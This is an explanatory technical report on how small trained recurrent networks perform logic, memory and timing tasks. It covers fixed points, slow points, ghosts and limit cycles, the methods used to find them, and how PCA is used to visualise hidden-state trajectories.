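# How small trained recurrent networks compute: fixed points and oscillations in logic, memory and timing tasks

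## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is a network whose units feed their activity back to one another, so its response at any moment depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. For years such networks were the default choice for speech, translation and other sequential data. The networks in this report are much smaller, mostly between fifty and a thousand units, and each does one elementary task, such as storing a bit or producing a rhythm when cued. Engineers train them on examples of the correct output without specifying a method, so researchers must work out afterwards which method a network uses. They usually treat the network as a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities together with a rule that determines their next values from their present values and the present input.

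Small trained networks are useful to neuroscientists because they are easier to study than biological circuits. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) explain in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* that a biological circuit is expensive to record from and hard to run under new conditions, and that nobody knows its exact equations. A network trained on the task an animal performs runs quickly, accepts any input, and has known equations, so it can stand in for the circuit or suggest hypotheses about it. Those hypotheses still need to be checked against the brain. Jarne and Laje (2019) warn in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size* that what emerges in a trained network may be typical of the model and not of the cortex.

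Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained AI systems produce their outputs, also study these networks. *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a page from Omri Barak's laboratory at the Technion, compares the position of machine-learning engineers to roughly understanding the laws of evolution without understanding the biology of a specific organism. Researchers can examine a small network completely. Even then, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) analyses the geometry and motion of the whole population of units, because going through hundreds of them one at a time is unwieldy.

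### The equations

List the activities of all N recurrent units at step t and call the list h(t). This is the hidden state, and it helps to picture it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the network runs, the point moves, and its path is the trajectory. The rule that moves it is

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + W_in x(t))

where x(t) is the input, W_in holds the weights from the inputs to the units, and W is the N-by-N matrix of weights among the units themselves. The function tanh squashes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line of slope 1; further out it flattens, or saturates. The output is a readout, a weighted sum of the hidden activities with no dynamics of its own:

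z(t) = W_out h(t)

Jarne and Laje's standard network has 50 units, two inputs and one output, so it has 2,500 recurrent weights, 100 input weights and 50 readout weights.

Many papers start from a continuous-time version:

τ dh/dt = −h + tanh(W h + W_in x)

The −h term is a leak that makes a unit's activity decay to zero, over a time set by τ, when nothing drives it. A computer simulates this equation in small time steps δ, adding δ/τ times the right-hand side to h at each step. If δ equals τ, the old h cancels and the result is the first equation, which is how Jarne and Laje derive theirs. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), the source of much of the method, uses a close variant in which the state is each unit's summed input and the tanh acts before the recurrent weights.

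### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, a program runs the network over the trial window, the period over which the network is trained and scored, and adds up the squared differences between output and target. Backpropagation through time then treats the run as one deep network with a layer for every time step. It stores the activities at each step and works backwards through them to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Jarne and Laje used this procedure with at least 15,000 noisy examples per task, in windows of 200 to 500 milliseconds. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey a wide range of network families and find that training at scale still relies mostly on backpropagation and its close relatives.

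*Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks* (Sussillo and Abbott, 2009) introduced FORCE learning, the main alternative in this literature. It starts with a random network whose spontaneous activity is chaotic and feeds the network's output back into it. At short intervals, the algorithm compares the output with the target and corrects the readout weights strongly enough to make the error small almost from the first correction. Further training reduces the amount of correction needed, until the weights can be fixed and the network can produce the target output without further correction. In the simplest version, only the readout weights change, but this also changes the recurrent dynamics because the output feeds back into the network.

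Both procedures score only the output. In a network with 50 units and a single readout, the hidden state can move in 49 independent directions without changing the output, and the error does not directly constrain that movement. The error also ignores everything after the trial window, so a network scored for 200 milliseconds gets the same score whether it holds its answer indefinitely or loses it at 300. Training therefore leaves the internal mechanism open. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with the older practice of building a network by hand around a known mechanism, which left nothing to discover afterwards. Jarne and Laje found different internal dynamics in networks trained on the same task, and Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, changed the mechanism of a trained memory network step by step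 while keeping its behaviour nearly constant.

### A one-unit latch

Most of the vocabulary needed to describe such mechanisms already applies to a single unit. Give it a recurrent weight of 1.5 and no input:

h → tanh(1.5h)

If the unit starts at 0.1, its activity goes through 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.70, then rises slowly to about 0.859 and stays there, because tanh(1.5 × 0.859) is about 0.859. Starting from −0.1 gives the same values with negative signs, and a unit that starts at exactly 0 stays at 0. The values −0.859, 0 and 0.859 are the unit's fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant.

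The slope of the update at each fixed point determines whether the point is stable. Here, the slope at a fixed point h is 1.5(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 1.5, so a small displacement grows by about half at each step and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.859 the slope is about 0.39, so a small displacement shrinks to about two-fifths of its size at each step and both points are stable.

A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) defines an attractor, under constant input, as a set of states with three properties: a trajectory that enters the set never leaves it, trajectories from some surrounding region converge to it, and no smaller part of the set has the first two properties. The starting states whose trajectories converge to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. For the latch, every positive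 value is in the basin of 0.859 and every negative value is in the basin of −0.859, with 0 on the border. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues interpret the first property as memory and the second as robustness, since the state returns to the attractor after a disturbance too small to push it out of the basin.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used this unit as a minimal store for one bit and showed that an input must exceed a threshold to flip it. With a weight of 1.5, the threshold is about 0.21. If the unit starts at −0.859, a steady input of 0.2 raises its activity slightly but never makes it positive, however long the input lasts. An input of 0.5 makes the activity positive in four steps, after which the unit climbs to 0.859 even if the input is removed. Raising the weight to 2 raises the threshold to about 0.53, which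 makes the bit harder to erase by accident but also harder to set.

If the weight is below 1, each update brings any two states closer together. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a system that does this everywhere has a single fixed point to which all states converge. The network therefore cannot retain a memory. As the weight passes 1, two new stable states appear. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or kind of attractors as a parameter varies. Ribeiro and colleagues show that networks can go through bifurcations during training when the task requires long memory.

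The main point of the 1994 paper was that stable memory is hard to learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation through time multiplies slopes along the trajectory. A latch resting at 0.859 contributes a factor of 0.39 per step, and after twenty steps the product is below one part in a hundred million, so an error at the end of a trial produces almost no gradient from the steps at the start. In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, training even this one unit became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer, although the latch works once its weights are in place.

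### Several units: Jacobian, eigenvalues and saddles

With more than one unit, the single slope becomes a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i, column j is the change in unit i's next activity per small change in unit j's present activity. At a fixed point of the tanh network, this entry is (1 − h_i²)W_ij, the connection weight reduced according to how saturated unit i is. At the origin no unit is saturated and the Jacobian equals W, which is why authors often plot the eigenvalues of W. At other fixed points, the Jacobian differs from W.

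Linearization approximates the network near a chosen state by the linear system that the Jacobian defines. A linear system has characteristic directions, and each step multiplies a displacement along any of them by a fixed number, the eigenvalue for that direction. With an eigenvalue of 1.5 the displacement grows by half at each step, and with 0.39 it shrinks to 39% of its size, as for the single unit. The approximation is accurate only close to the chosen state, and how close depends on the network.

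Two latches with no connection between them have nine fixed points, since each unit can rest at −0.859, 0 or 0.859. The four with both units away from zero are attractors and store two bits. At (0, 0) both eigenvalues are 1.5, so the point repels in every direction. The remaining four, such as (0.859, 0), have one eigenvalue of 0.39 and one of 1.5. These are saddles, which activity approaches along one direction and leaves along the other. Activity approaches (0.859, 0) along the line where the second unit is exactly zero, which is the border between the basins of (0.859, 0.859) and (0.859, −0.859). A state slightly to one side of this line drifts towards the saddle, slows, and then leaves for the attractor on its own side. Sussillo and Barak consider saddles with only a few unstable directions especially informative, because they can gather trajectories from a large volume of the space and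 send them to two different outcomes.

### A two-unit rotator

Two connected units are enough for a rhythm. Let R be the matrix that rotates the plane by 30 degrees, and update the pair by

h → tanh(1.2 R h)

Near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, each step turns the state by 30 degrees and moves it 20 per cent further out. A state that starts at (0.1, 0) is 0.17 from the origin after three steps, 0.28 after six and 0.58 after twelve, which is roughly one full turn. By then saturation is slowing the growth. Within another couple of turns saturation offsets the growth, and the state circles on a closed loop about 0.75 from the origin. A state that starts outside the loop spirals inwards to it.

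The Jacobian at the origin is 1.2R. Its eigenvalues are the complex pair 1.2(cos 30° ± i sin 30°), and a complex pair always means rotation. Their modulus is the growth factor per step, 1.2, and their angle is the rotation per step, 30°. The linearization therefore predicts a period of twelve steps, but not the size of the loop, which depends on the nonlinearity of tanh.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed trajectory that repeats forever, and a stable one attracts neighbouring trajectories. The term fits exactly in continuous time. In a network that updates in discrete steps, the points of one lap may differ from those of the next, although all of them lie on the same loop. Mathematicians call this motion quasi-periodic, but the trained-network literature often calls it a limit cycle too. The rotator goes back to *SO(2)-Networks as Neural Oscillators*, in which Pasemann, Hild and Zahedi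 showed that two units wired as a rotation produce nearly sinusoidal signals whose frequency a single parameter controls. In *Adaptive Neural Oscillator with Synaptic Plasticity Enabling Fast Resonance Tuning*, Nachstedt, Wörgötter and Manoonpong set the growth factor to 1.01 instead of 1.2 and obtained a small oscillation, with an amplitude of about 0.2 and a frequency almost proportional to the rotation angle.

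### The two stability rules

For a network that updates in discrete steps, the Jacobian at a fixed point describes what a small displacement becomes at the next step. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a modulus below 1, and unstable if any has a modulus above 1. For a continuous-time network, the Jacobian describes how fast the displacement changes, and the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. If the largest modulus is exactly 1 in discrete time, or the largest real part is exactly 0 in continuous time, the linearization does not determine stability.

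The discrete-time and continuous-time versions of a network have the same fixed points but different stability rules, which are easy to confuse. With τ set to 1, the leak in the continuous-time version subtracts 1 from each eigenvalue. For the latch, 1.5 becomes 0.5 and 0.39 becomes −0.61, so 0 is still unstable and the outer states are still stable. The rotator's stability can change. With a rotation of 60 degrees, the eigenvalues at the origin have modulus 1.2 in discrete time, and the network oscillates. In continuous time their real part is 1.2 × cos 60° − 1, or −0.4, and activity near the origin dies away.

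The fixed points also depend on the input, because each constant input defines its own map. Under a steady input of 0.3, the one-unit latch has only one fixed point, and the other two return when the input ends. Researchers therefore usually analyse the network with the input off for brief pulses and on for a lasting input.

### The tasks

Most tasks in this literature take a few standard forms. In the logic tasks, two input channels may each carry a brief pulse at the same moment. Shortly afterwards, the output must go high if there were two pulses (AND), at least one (OR) or exactly one (XOR), and otherwise stay low. In the flip-flop task, the output must hold the value set by the most recent relevant pulse. Some versions use one channel to set the bit and another to reset it, while others use several channels, each carrying positive and negative pulses for its own bit. In the sine-wave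 task, the network must produce a sine wave at a frequency specified by the level of a constant input. In the pulse-triggered oscillation task, the output must stay low until a pulse arrives and then oscillate, at 30 hertz in Jarne and Laje's version. In the delayed-response task, the network must produce an output pulse at a fixed interval after the input pulse, 20 milliseconds in their basic version, and no output if no pulse came.

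## Finding fixed points and slow points

A network of one or two units is simple enough to solve by hand, but there is no general formula for the fixed points of a network of a hundred. Running the network until it settles finds only attractors. It misses saddles, which attract activity along some directions and repel it along others. Simulated activity almost always has some component along a repelling direction, if only from rounding error, and that component grows until the state leaves the saddle. Running the equations backwards in time turns points that repel in every direction into attractors, but it only swaps a saddle's attracting and repelling directions, so the saddle still repels activity.

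Sussillo and Barak wanted the saddles as well, so they searched for states where the network moves slowly, whichever way it is heading.

### Minimising the speed

Let F(h) be the velocity of the hidden state while the input stays constant. In a continuous-time network F is simply dh/dt. In a network that updates in steps it is the update minus the present state, F(h) = tanh(W h + W_in x) − h. The method minimises

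q(h) = ½|F(h)|²

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. During the search the weights stay frozen, and the optimiser adjusts the hidden state itself until q stops falling.

The one-unit latch with a weight of 1.5 shows how minimising q differs from simulating the network. In a simulation that starts at 0.1, the unit climbs to 0.859. An optimiser that starts at 0.1 and reduces q ends at 0, the unstable fixed point. The unit's speed peaks at about ±0.44, so every search that starts between those values ends at 0, and the rest end at 0.859 or −0.859.

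The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Close to a fixed point, F is approximately Jδ, where δ is the displacement from the point and J is the Jacobian of F there. So q is approximately ½|Jδ|², and squaring removes the sign. Unless J has an eigenvalue of zero, q therefore curves upward from the fixed point in every direction, whether activity along that direction grows or decays.

As a procedure, the method runs as follows.

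1. Run the trained network on ordinary trials, record its hidden states, and take a random sample of them as starting points. Sussillo and Barak took 600 for their three-bit memory network.
2. Choose a constant input and hold it throughout the search.
3. From each starting point, adjust the hidden state to reduce q. To find fixed points, continue until the optimiser can go no lower. To find slow points, stop as soon as q falls below a chosen cut-off.
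4. Label an end point a fixed point if q is zero to within numerical tolerance. If the optimiser has stuck at a higher value, the end point is a local minimum of the speed.
5. Merge end points that lie within a small distance of one another.
6. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each remaining point.
7. Sort the points by their number of unstable directions. Attractors have none, saddles have some, and repellers are unstable in every direction.

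Starting the search from recorded states keeps it close to the activity the network produces during the task. A fixed point far from all of that activity may have no effect on it.

Step 6 needs care in a network that updates in steps, because the rule that eigenvalues with modulus below 1 mean stability applies to the Jacobian of the update, not to that of F. The Jacobian of F is the Jacobian of the update minus the identity matrix, so each of its eigenvalues is lower by 1. At the latch's unstable point, the update has slope 1.5 and F has slope 0.5, so applying the rule to F would wrongly classify the point as stable.

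### A two-dimensional example

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search on a system small enough to check by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second line is zero only where x₂ is half of x₁, and the first only where x₂ is 0 or x₁ is ±1. That leaves three fixed points, (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian is

[[−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²], [½, −1]]

with the rows in order. At the origin it becomes [[0, 1], [½, −1]], whose eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0 and come to 0.37 and −1.37. In continuous time a positive eigenvalue means growth, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points the Jacobian is [[−1, 0], [½, −1]], which has the eigenvalue −1 twice, and both points are attractors.

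The running system goes from (0.1, 0) to (1, ½), while a search that reduces q from the same point goes to the origin. In a real application, nobody knows in advance where the saddle is. Sussillo and Barak imitate this by finding simulated trajectories that approach a common region and then separate. They start several searches from states on those trajectories, and two of the searches end at the saddle.

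### Where linearization is valid

A fixed point is useful because the network is nearly linear around it. Expanding F around a chosen state h* gives three leading terms: the drift F(h*), the linear term Jδ, and a curvature term that grows with the square of the displacement. Sussillo and Barak ask for the linear term to exceed both of the others:

|Jδ| > |F(h*)|

|Jδ| > |½ δ F″(h*) δ|

where F″ holds the second derivatives. At a fixed point the drift is zero, so only curvature limits the region. Around the attractor (1, ½), moving x₁ by 0.1 gives a linear term of about 0.11 and a curvature term of 0.005. For a displacement of 1 the two are 1.1 and 0.5, and the linear picture is already rough.

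The inequalities can hold even when the drift is not exactly zero. If the drift is small, the linear term can still dominate in a ring around the point, far enough out to exceed the drift and close enough in to exceed the quadratic term. This justifies linearizing at slow points, and it means linearization can also work far from a fixed point. In the sine-wave network, where activity circles far from any fixed point, Sussillo and Barak found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every trajectory.

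### Ghosts

Their second small system shows how a slow point can arise without any fixed point nearby:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. When a is −0.3, there are two fixed points, a saddle at about −0.05 and an attractor at about 1.05 in both coordinates. As a rises, they approach each other and merge at (½, ½) when a reaches 0. When a is positive, there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2). Trajectories from a wide area funnel through this point and slow down. Sussillo and Barak call it a ghost.

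The Jacobian at the ghost is [[−1, 1], [1, −1]]. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives zero, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), so the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. (Sussillo and Barak mistakenly print −√2 for the second.) Activity therefore moves quickly onto the diagonal and then slowly along it. The linear term is zero along the diagonal, so the inequalities fail there and the motion comes from the drift of −a/2 in each coordinate. Perpendicular to the diagonal, the inequalities hold from about 0.1 to 4 units away when a is 0.3. For small a, the passage takes roughly 2π/√a units of time. With a at 0.01, that is about 60 units, so a network scored over 20 units would appear to have stopped.

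The Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue at every local minimum of q where F is not zero. The gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian multiplied by F, and it must be zero at a minimum. When F is not zero, this is possible only if the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. In a step-by-step network, this corresponds to an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in the update, so every ghost is on the boundary between stability and instability.

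The latch also has a ghost, a slow region where its lower fixed point used to be. An input of 0.22, just above the threshold for flipping, removes that fixed point, but the unit still takes 32 steps to cross zero, compared with four at an input of 0.5. For about ten of those 32 steps, its state is near −0.58 and moves by less than 0.01 per step.

### A sheet of slow points

A network at a fixed point stays in the same state forever, but training uses trials of finite length. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) therefore argues that we should expect trained networks to have approximate fixed points. Sussillo and Barak add that, with noise, a fixed point and a very slow point may be indistinguishable.

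The main evidence is a 100-unit network that outputs the average of its last two input pulses, so it has to remember two continuous values, the heights of those pulses. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random height between −1 and 1, and the pulses came 5 to 30 seconds apart. Another input marked when a pulse was on. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, all with q at most 10⁻⁴. At each of them, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 directions decayed fast, so activity quickly reaches the sheet and then hardly moves. An engineer building such a memory by hand might instead use a plane of exact fixed points, with one axis for each value.

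To see how activity moves on the sheet, Sussillo and Barak ran the network from points on it for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 for an ordinary trial. The states drifted slowly along the sheet, and two points organised their motion. The first attracts states along both directions of the sheet, while the second attracts them along one direction and repels them along the other. Sussillo and Barak treat both as fixed points because q is around 10⁻²¹, though they allow that both might be ghosts. The distinction does not matter for the task, because the next pulse arrives long before activity has drifted far.

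They then tested whether the slow points were enough to reproduce the computation. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ and built a substitute network that, at every time step, finds the slow point nearest to the current state and applies the linear system defined there. The original network processed the one-second pulse, and the substitute took over for the next 20 seconds. After a pulse, the network must store the new value and move the previous one into the place of the value before it. The substitute's mean squared error was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the previous one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, compared with a typical size of 0.58 for pulse heights spread evenly between −1 and 1. The linear systems therefore reproduce the storing of the new value well, but the moving of the previous one only roughly.

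A perfect plane of fixed points would be fragile, since almost any change to the weights would disturb its zero eigenvalues. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights, the output began to drift, q rose at every slow point, and a fixed point appeared away from the sheet. The mean squared error averaged less than 0.01, a large increase from around 10⁻⁷. The search still found the sheet of slow points, in about the same place as before.

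### What the search can miss or misjudge

No set of starting states is certain to lead to every fixed point, and researchers differ widely in how many they use. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 hidden states, recorded while networks classified text. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from six states for each rhythm: the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. Each search therefore starts within one small neighbourhood. Some networks have too many fixed points to list in full. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) cites a proof that in random networks just past the onset of chaos, the number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units.

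*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) provides the most direct evidence that a search can miss fixed points. Katz and Reggia ran their own finder and an existing one on the same 64-unit network. Their finder found 694 fixed points that the existing one missed, and the existing one found 476 that theirs missed. A search is therefore much better evidence that a network has at least a certain number of fixed points than that it has no others.

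Researchers choose their own cut-offs for q and also define q differently, so the published values are hard to compare. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* accepts points with q below 10⁻⁸ and the rhythm-switching study accepts points below 10⁻¹⁰, while Sussillo and Barak set their tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for isolated fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides the squared speed by the number of units instead of by two, which makes q fifty times smaller in a network of 100 units moving at the same speed. The rhythm-switching study omits the factor of ½ and lets each unit have its own time constant, so slow units contribute less to q.

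A cut-off is easier to judge when converted to a distance. In the moving-average network, q = 10⁻⁴ means a speed of 0.014 per second. If that speed stayed constant, the state would move 0.4 units through the hidden-state space during the longest gap between pulses. At q = 10⁻¹⁰, it would move 0.0004 units. A cut-off can also be too strict. When Sussillo and Barak chose points for the substitute network, they found that stricter values made each linear system more accurate but left parts of the sheet uncovered. A similar problem arose in the navigation study, where attractors were located by letting activity relax. Beyond a certain amount of relaxation, the agent's position became harder to decode from the relaxed activity, because it had moved on to fixed points irrelevant to the task.

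Every result also depends on the input held constant during the search. Sussillo and Barak held the input at zero for the pulse-driven tasks, which leaves out what happens during a pulse. Zero input is even less natural for text, where a new word arrives at every step. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, generally use zero as the average input, or the value of a lasting context signal if the task has one.

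Eigenvalues close to the stability boundary also cause difficulty. Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a fixed point if no eigenvalue lies on the boundary, but memory tasks tend to produce eigenvalues on or very near it. A latch with a weight of exactly 1 has slope 1 at zero, so its linearization predicts that a small activity will stay constant forever. The activity actually decays, but takes about 450 steps to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Near the boundary, a small numerical error can also change how a point is classified. An eigenvalue of 0.975 halves a displacement in about 27 steps and one of 1.025 doubles it in about 28, so the attractor and the saddle behave much alike over a ten-step trial. Smith and colleagues report that the theorem's exception for eigenvalues on the boundary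 has not caused major trouble in practice.

Even eigenvalues well inside the boundary say only what happens eventually. Consider an update whose Jacobian at a fixed point is

[[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]]

A displacement can grow before it decays, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5. A displacement of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.5), then (5, 0.25), then (3.75, 0.125). Its length is still 2.5 after four steps and falls below 1 only at the sixth. This happens because the second unit strongly drives the first but receives no input from it, so the second unit's activity passes through the first before dying away. Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles; in this case they coincide. Recurrent weights are rarely symmetric, so trained networks can behave in this way. A disturbance may then grow enough to cross into another basin even when the eigenvalues indicate stability,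 and a network can also carry a signal for several steps without a slow point. The largest singular value of the Jacobian gives the greatest possible growth in one step, which is a factor of about 5.05 here.

Smith and colleagues note that the standard search returns a collection of fixed points but no rule for choosing which one to use for a given state. When they used the nearest one and ran the linear approximation forward for many steps, errors built up until the trajectory diverged, so they could compare the standard method only on predictions one step ahead. To address this, they train a switching linear model alongside the network.

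### Other ways of finding fixed points

Most researchers now use ready-made code. *FixedPointFinder*, a toolbox Golub and Sussillo released in 2018, automates the q method and has the same limits. It first supported networks built in TensorFlow and later added PyTorch. The defaults in such tools are worth checking. In rnntoolkit, a separate PyTorch package with a similar finder, the target is q below 10⁻¹², but the search also stops when q no longer improves or after 5,000 iterations, so a returned point may not have reached the target. The finder also merges points closer than 0.001 and discards those far from the starting states. On a continuous sheet, the number of "unique" points therefore depends more on the merging distance and the number of starts than on the network.

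Katz and Reggia's method finds fixed points by following a curve instead of searching from many starting points. They choose a direction c and look for states where the network's velocity is parallel to it, so that F(h) = αc for some number α. With N units this gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns, the hidden state and α, and the solutions form curves that they call a directional fiber. The velocity is zero exactly where α is zero, so every fixed point lies on the fiber. For the one-unit latch, the fiber is the graph of tanh(1.5h) − h, and following it from left to right finds the three fixed points where it crosses zero.

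In a larger network, the program computes the direction of the curve at its current position, takes a step that way, and corrects the result with Newton's method. Katz and Reggia derive a step size that guarantees the walk will not jump to another part of the curve, provided the weight matrix is invertible. They reject any point whose speed exceeds a calculated bound on the rounding error in F, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off. The 476 fixed points their finder missed must also lie on the fiber, either on separate pieces of it or beyond where the walk ended. Because the walk does not depend on recorded activity, it can reach fixed points far from the network's normal states. The researcher must then decide which of them matter.

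Fixed points can be found exactly in networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any given pattern of active and silent units, the update is linear, so a candidate fixed point can be found by solving one matrix equation. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if its signs match the pattern. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) calls matching solutions real and the others virtual. For example, suppose a single unit updates to 0.5z − 1 when its value z is negative and to 2z − 1 when z is positive. The solutions are −2 and 1, and both are real because each has the sign its equation assumes. If the constant changes from −1 to +1, the solutions become 2 and −1. Both now have the wrong sign, so the unit has no fixed point.

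A network of M units has 2^M patterns, more than a million for twenty units, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. SCYFI, an algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, starts with a random pattern and solves for the fixed point. If the solution is virtual, its signs give the next pattern to try. After finding a fixed point or failing a set number of times, the algorithm restarts from a new random pattern. In test networks with one known fixed point, the number of patterns it had to examine grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units, depending on the network's eigenvalues. The search almost surely succeeds with enough restarts, but Eisenmann and colleagues could prove strong results about its speed only under particular conditions on the weights.

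SCYFI needs no cut-off for q and cannot return a ghost as a fixed point. But if a memory network held its values on an approximate sheet, SCYFI would find only the few true fixed points and miss the slow points that store the values. If the sheet were exact, the matrix would have no inverse and the formula would fail. SCYFI also does not apply directly to the tanh networks common in this literature, because they have no linear regions.

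Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to continuous time in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*. The search through patterns is the same, but the equation for each region now sets the velocity to zero. They applied it to a network with 20 variables and 10 ReLUs, which give 1,024 regions. The network was trained on chaotic trajectories of the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere. The training data didn't directly indicate the equations' fixed points, but the search found fixed points in the network that could be compared with the known ones. They can also solve for limit cycles.

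Once a saddle is located exactly, it can be used to trace the border between two basins, which is the set of states that converge to the saddle. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, start in the saddle's linear region, where the border is a flat surface spanned by the stable directions. They sample points on it, run them backwards into neighbouring regions, fit a new piece of surface there, and repeat. They assume that the network's update has a unique inverse. Earlier methods worked only in systems of about five dimensions or fewer.

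## Viewing hidden-unit activity through principal components

Fixed points and the trajectories between them are hard to picture because each hidden state is a list of fifty or a hundred numbers. Researchers therefore plot both in two or three dimensions, nearly always using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in hidden-state space along which the recorded activity varies most, and the first few become the axes of the plot.

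### The procedure

Run the trained network on a set of trials and record the hidden state at every step. Stack the states as the rows of a matrix, with one column per unit. A hundred trials of 200 steps in a 50-unit network give 20,000 rows and 50 columns. Then subtract each column's mean, so that every entry is a deviation from that unit's average. If X is the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

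C = XᵀX / (number of rows)

Its entry for units i and j is large and positive if the two rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, q₁, q₂ and so on. They are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the activity along q_k. The coordinate of a hidden state h on component k, called its score, is

q_kᵀ(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the list of column means. Joining the scores of one trial in order of time gives the projected trajectory.

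Fixed points are projected onto the same plot using the same h̄ and the same components. Both are usually computed without the fixed points, so a saddle that trajectories seldom approach may lie far outside the plotted plane. In the plot, it can then appear to sit on a trajectory that never comes near it.

### Choices that change the picture

The choice of trials matters because a direction in which the state rarely changes has little variance. Three unconnected latches, each resting at 0.859 or −0.859, together have eight attractors at the corners of a cube. If two of the bits are each positive in half of the recorded states and the third in only a tenth, all independently, the variances are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.27. The first two components then account for 85% of the variance, but a plot of them shows the eight attractors as only four points because it leaves out the third bit. With balanced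 trials, the three variances are equal and two components account for only 67%, so the researcher can at least tell that something is missing.

Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a primer on PCA for recordings of human brain activity, that fitting each condition separately produces different axes, so the trajectories are not directly comparable. Comparing conditions requires one shared fit. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so a plot and its mirror image are the same result. Comparing two networks therefore requires a similarity score that ignores reflections and rotations.

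Activity common to all trials can also dominate the leading component. Vyas and colleagues report that during arm movements, the largest component of motor cortex activity is the same for every movement and reflects only its timing. Subtracting the average time course before fitting removes such a component, but because the subtracted mean changes from step to step, a fixed point no longer stays in one place in the plot.

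Including the input periods can have just as large an effect. Suppose a pulse pushes the hidden state 5 units along one direction for 5% of the recorded time, while a stored bit holds it 0.8 units to either side of the centre along another. The variance is 25 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.19, along the pulse direction and only 0.64 along the bit direction, so the first component shows the pulse. If the researcher fits only the periods between pulses, the first component shows the bit. Fitting only these periods usually gives a better view of fixed points found with the input off, but it may hide how a pulse moves the state from one fixed point to another.

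Some researchers also divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which stops a few strongly varying units from dominating. Hadid and colleagues advise against doing this automatically, since differences in amplitude may be meaningful. In a tanh network, all units already share the range from −1 to 1, and the division would magnify units that hardly respond. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* rescales the scores after the fit, stretching every component to the range from −1 to 1. This makes weak responses to the input visible, but it also makes a faint ripple look as large as the main signal.

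There is no general rule for how many components to keep. Hadid and colleagues say that five to seven often account for 80 to 90% of the variance, even in recordings with very many channels. Vyas and colleagues find plots of two or three components instructive, but say that quantitative analyses should use enough components to capture nearly all the variance. A component that explains much of the variance may still be irrelevant to the task, because activity can vary strongly along directions that do not drive the output.

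### Why small tasks give few components

In a small task, the hidden state can vary in only a few ways. Each input channel pushes it along one direction, and the recurrent weights then move it towards attractors or slow points while most other displacements decay. The two-dimensional sheet in Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network is an example.

The number of components can still exceed the number of variables the network stores. A single angle gives the position on a ring, but plotting the ring takes two components, and a curve that twists through the space takes more. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) therefore distinguishes a subspace, the flat space spanned by the axes that a method such as PCA returns, from a manifold, the possibly curved set of states that a circuit occupies.

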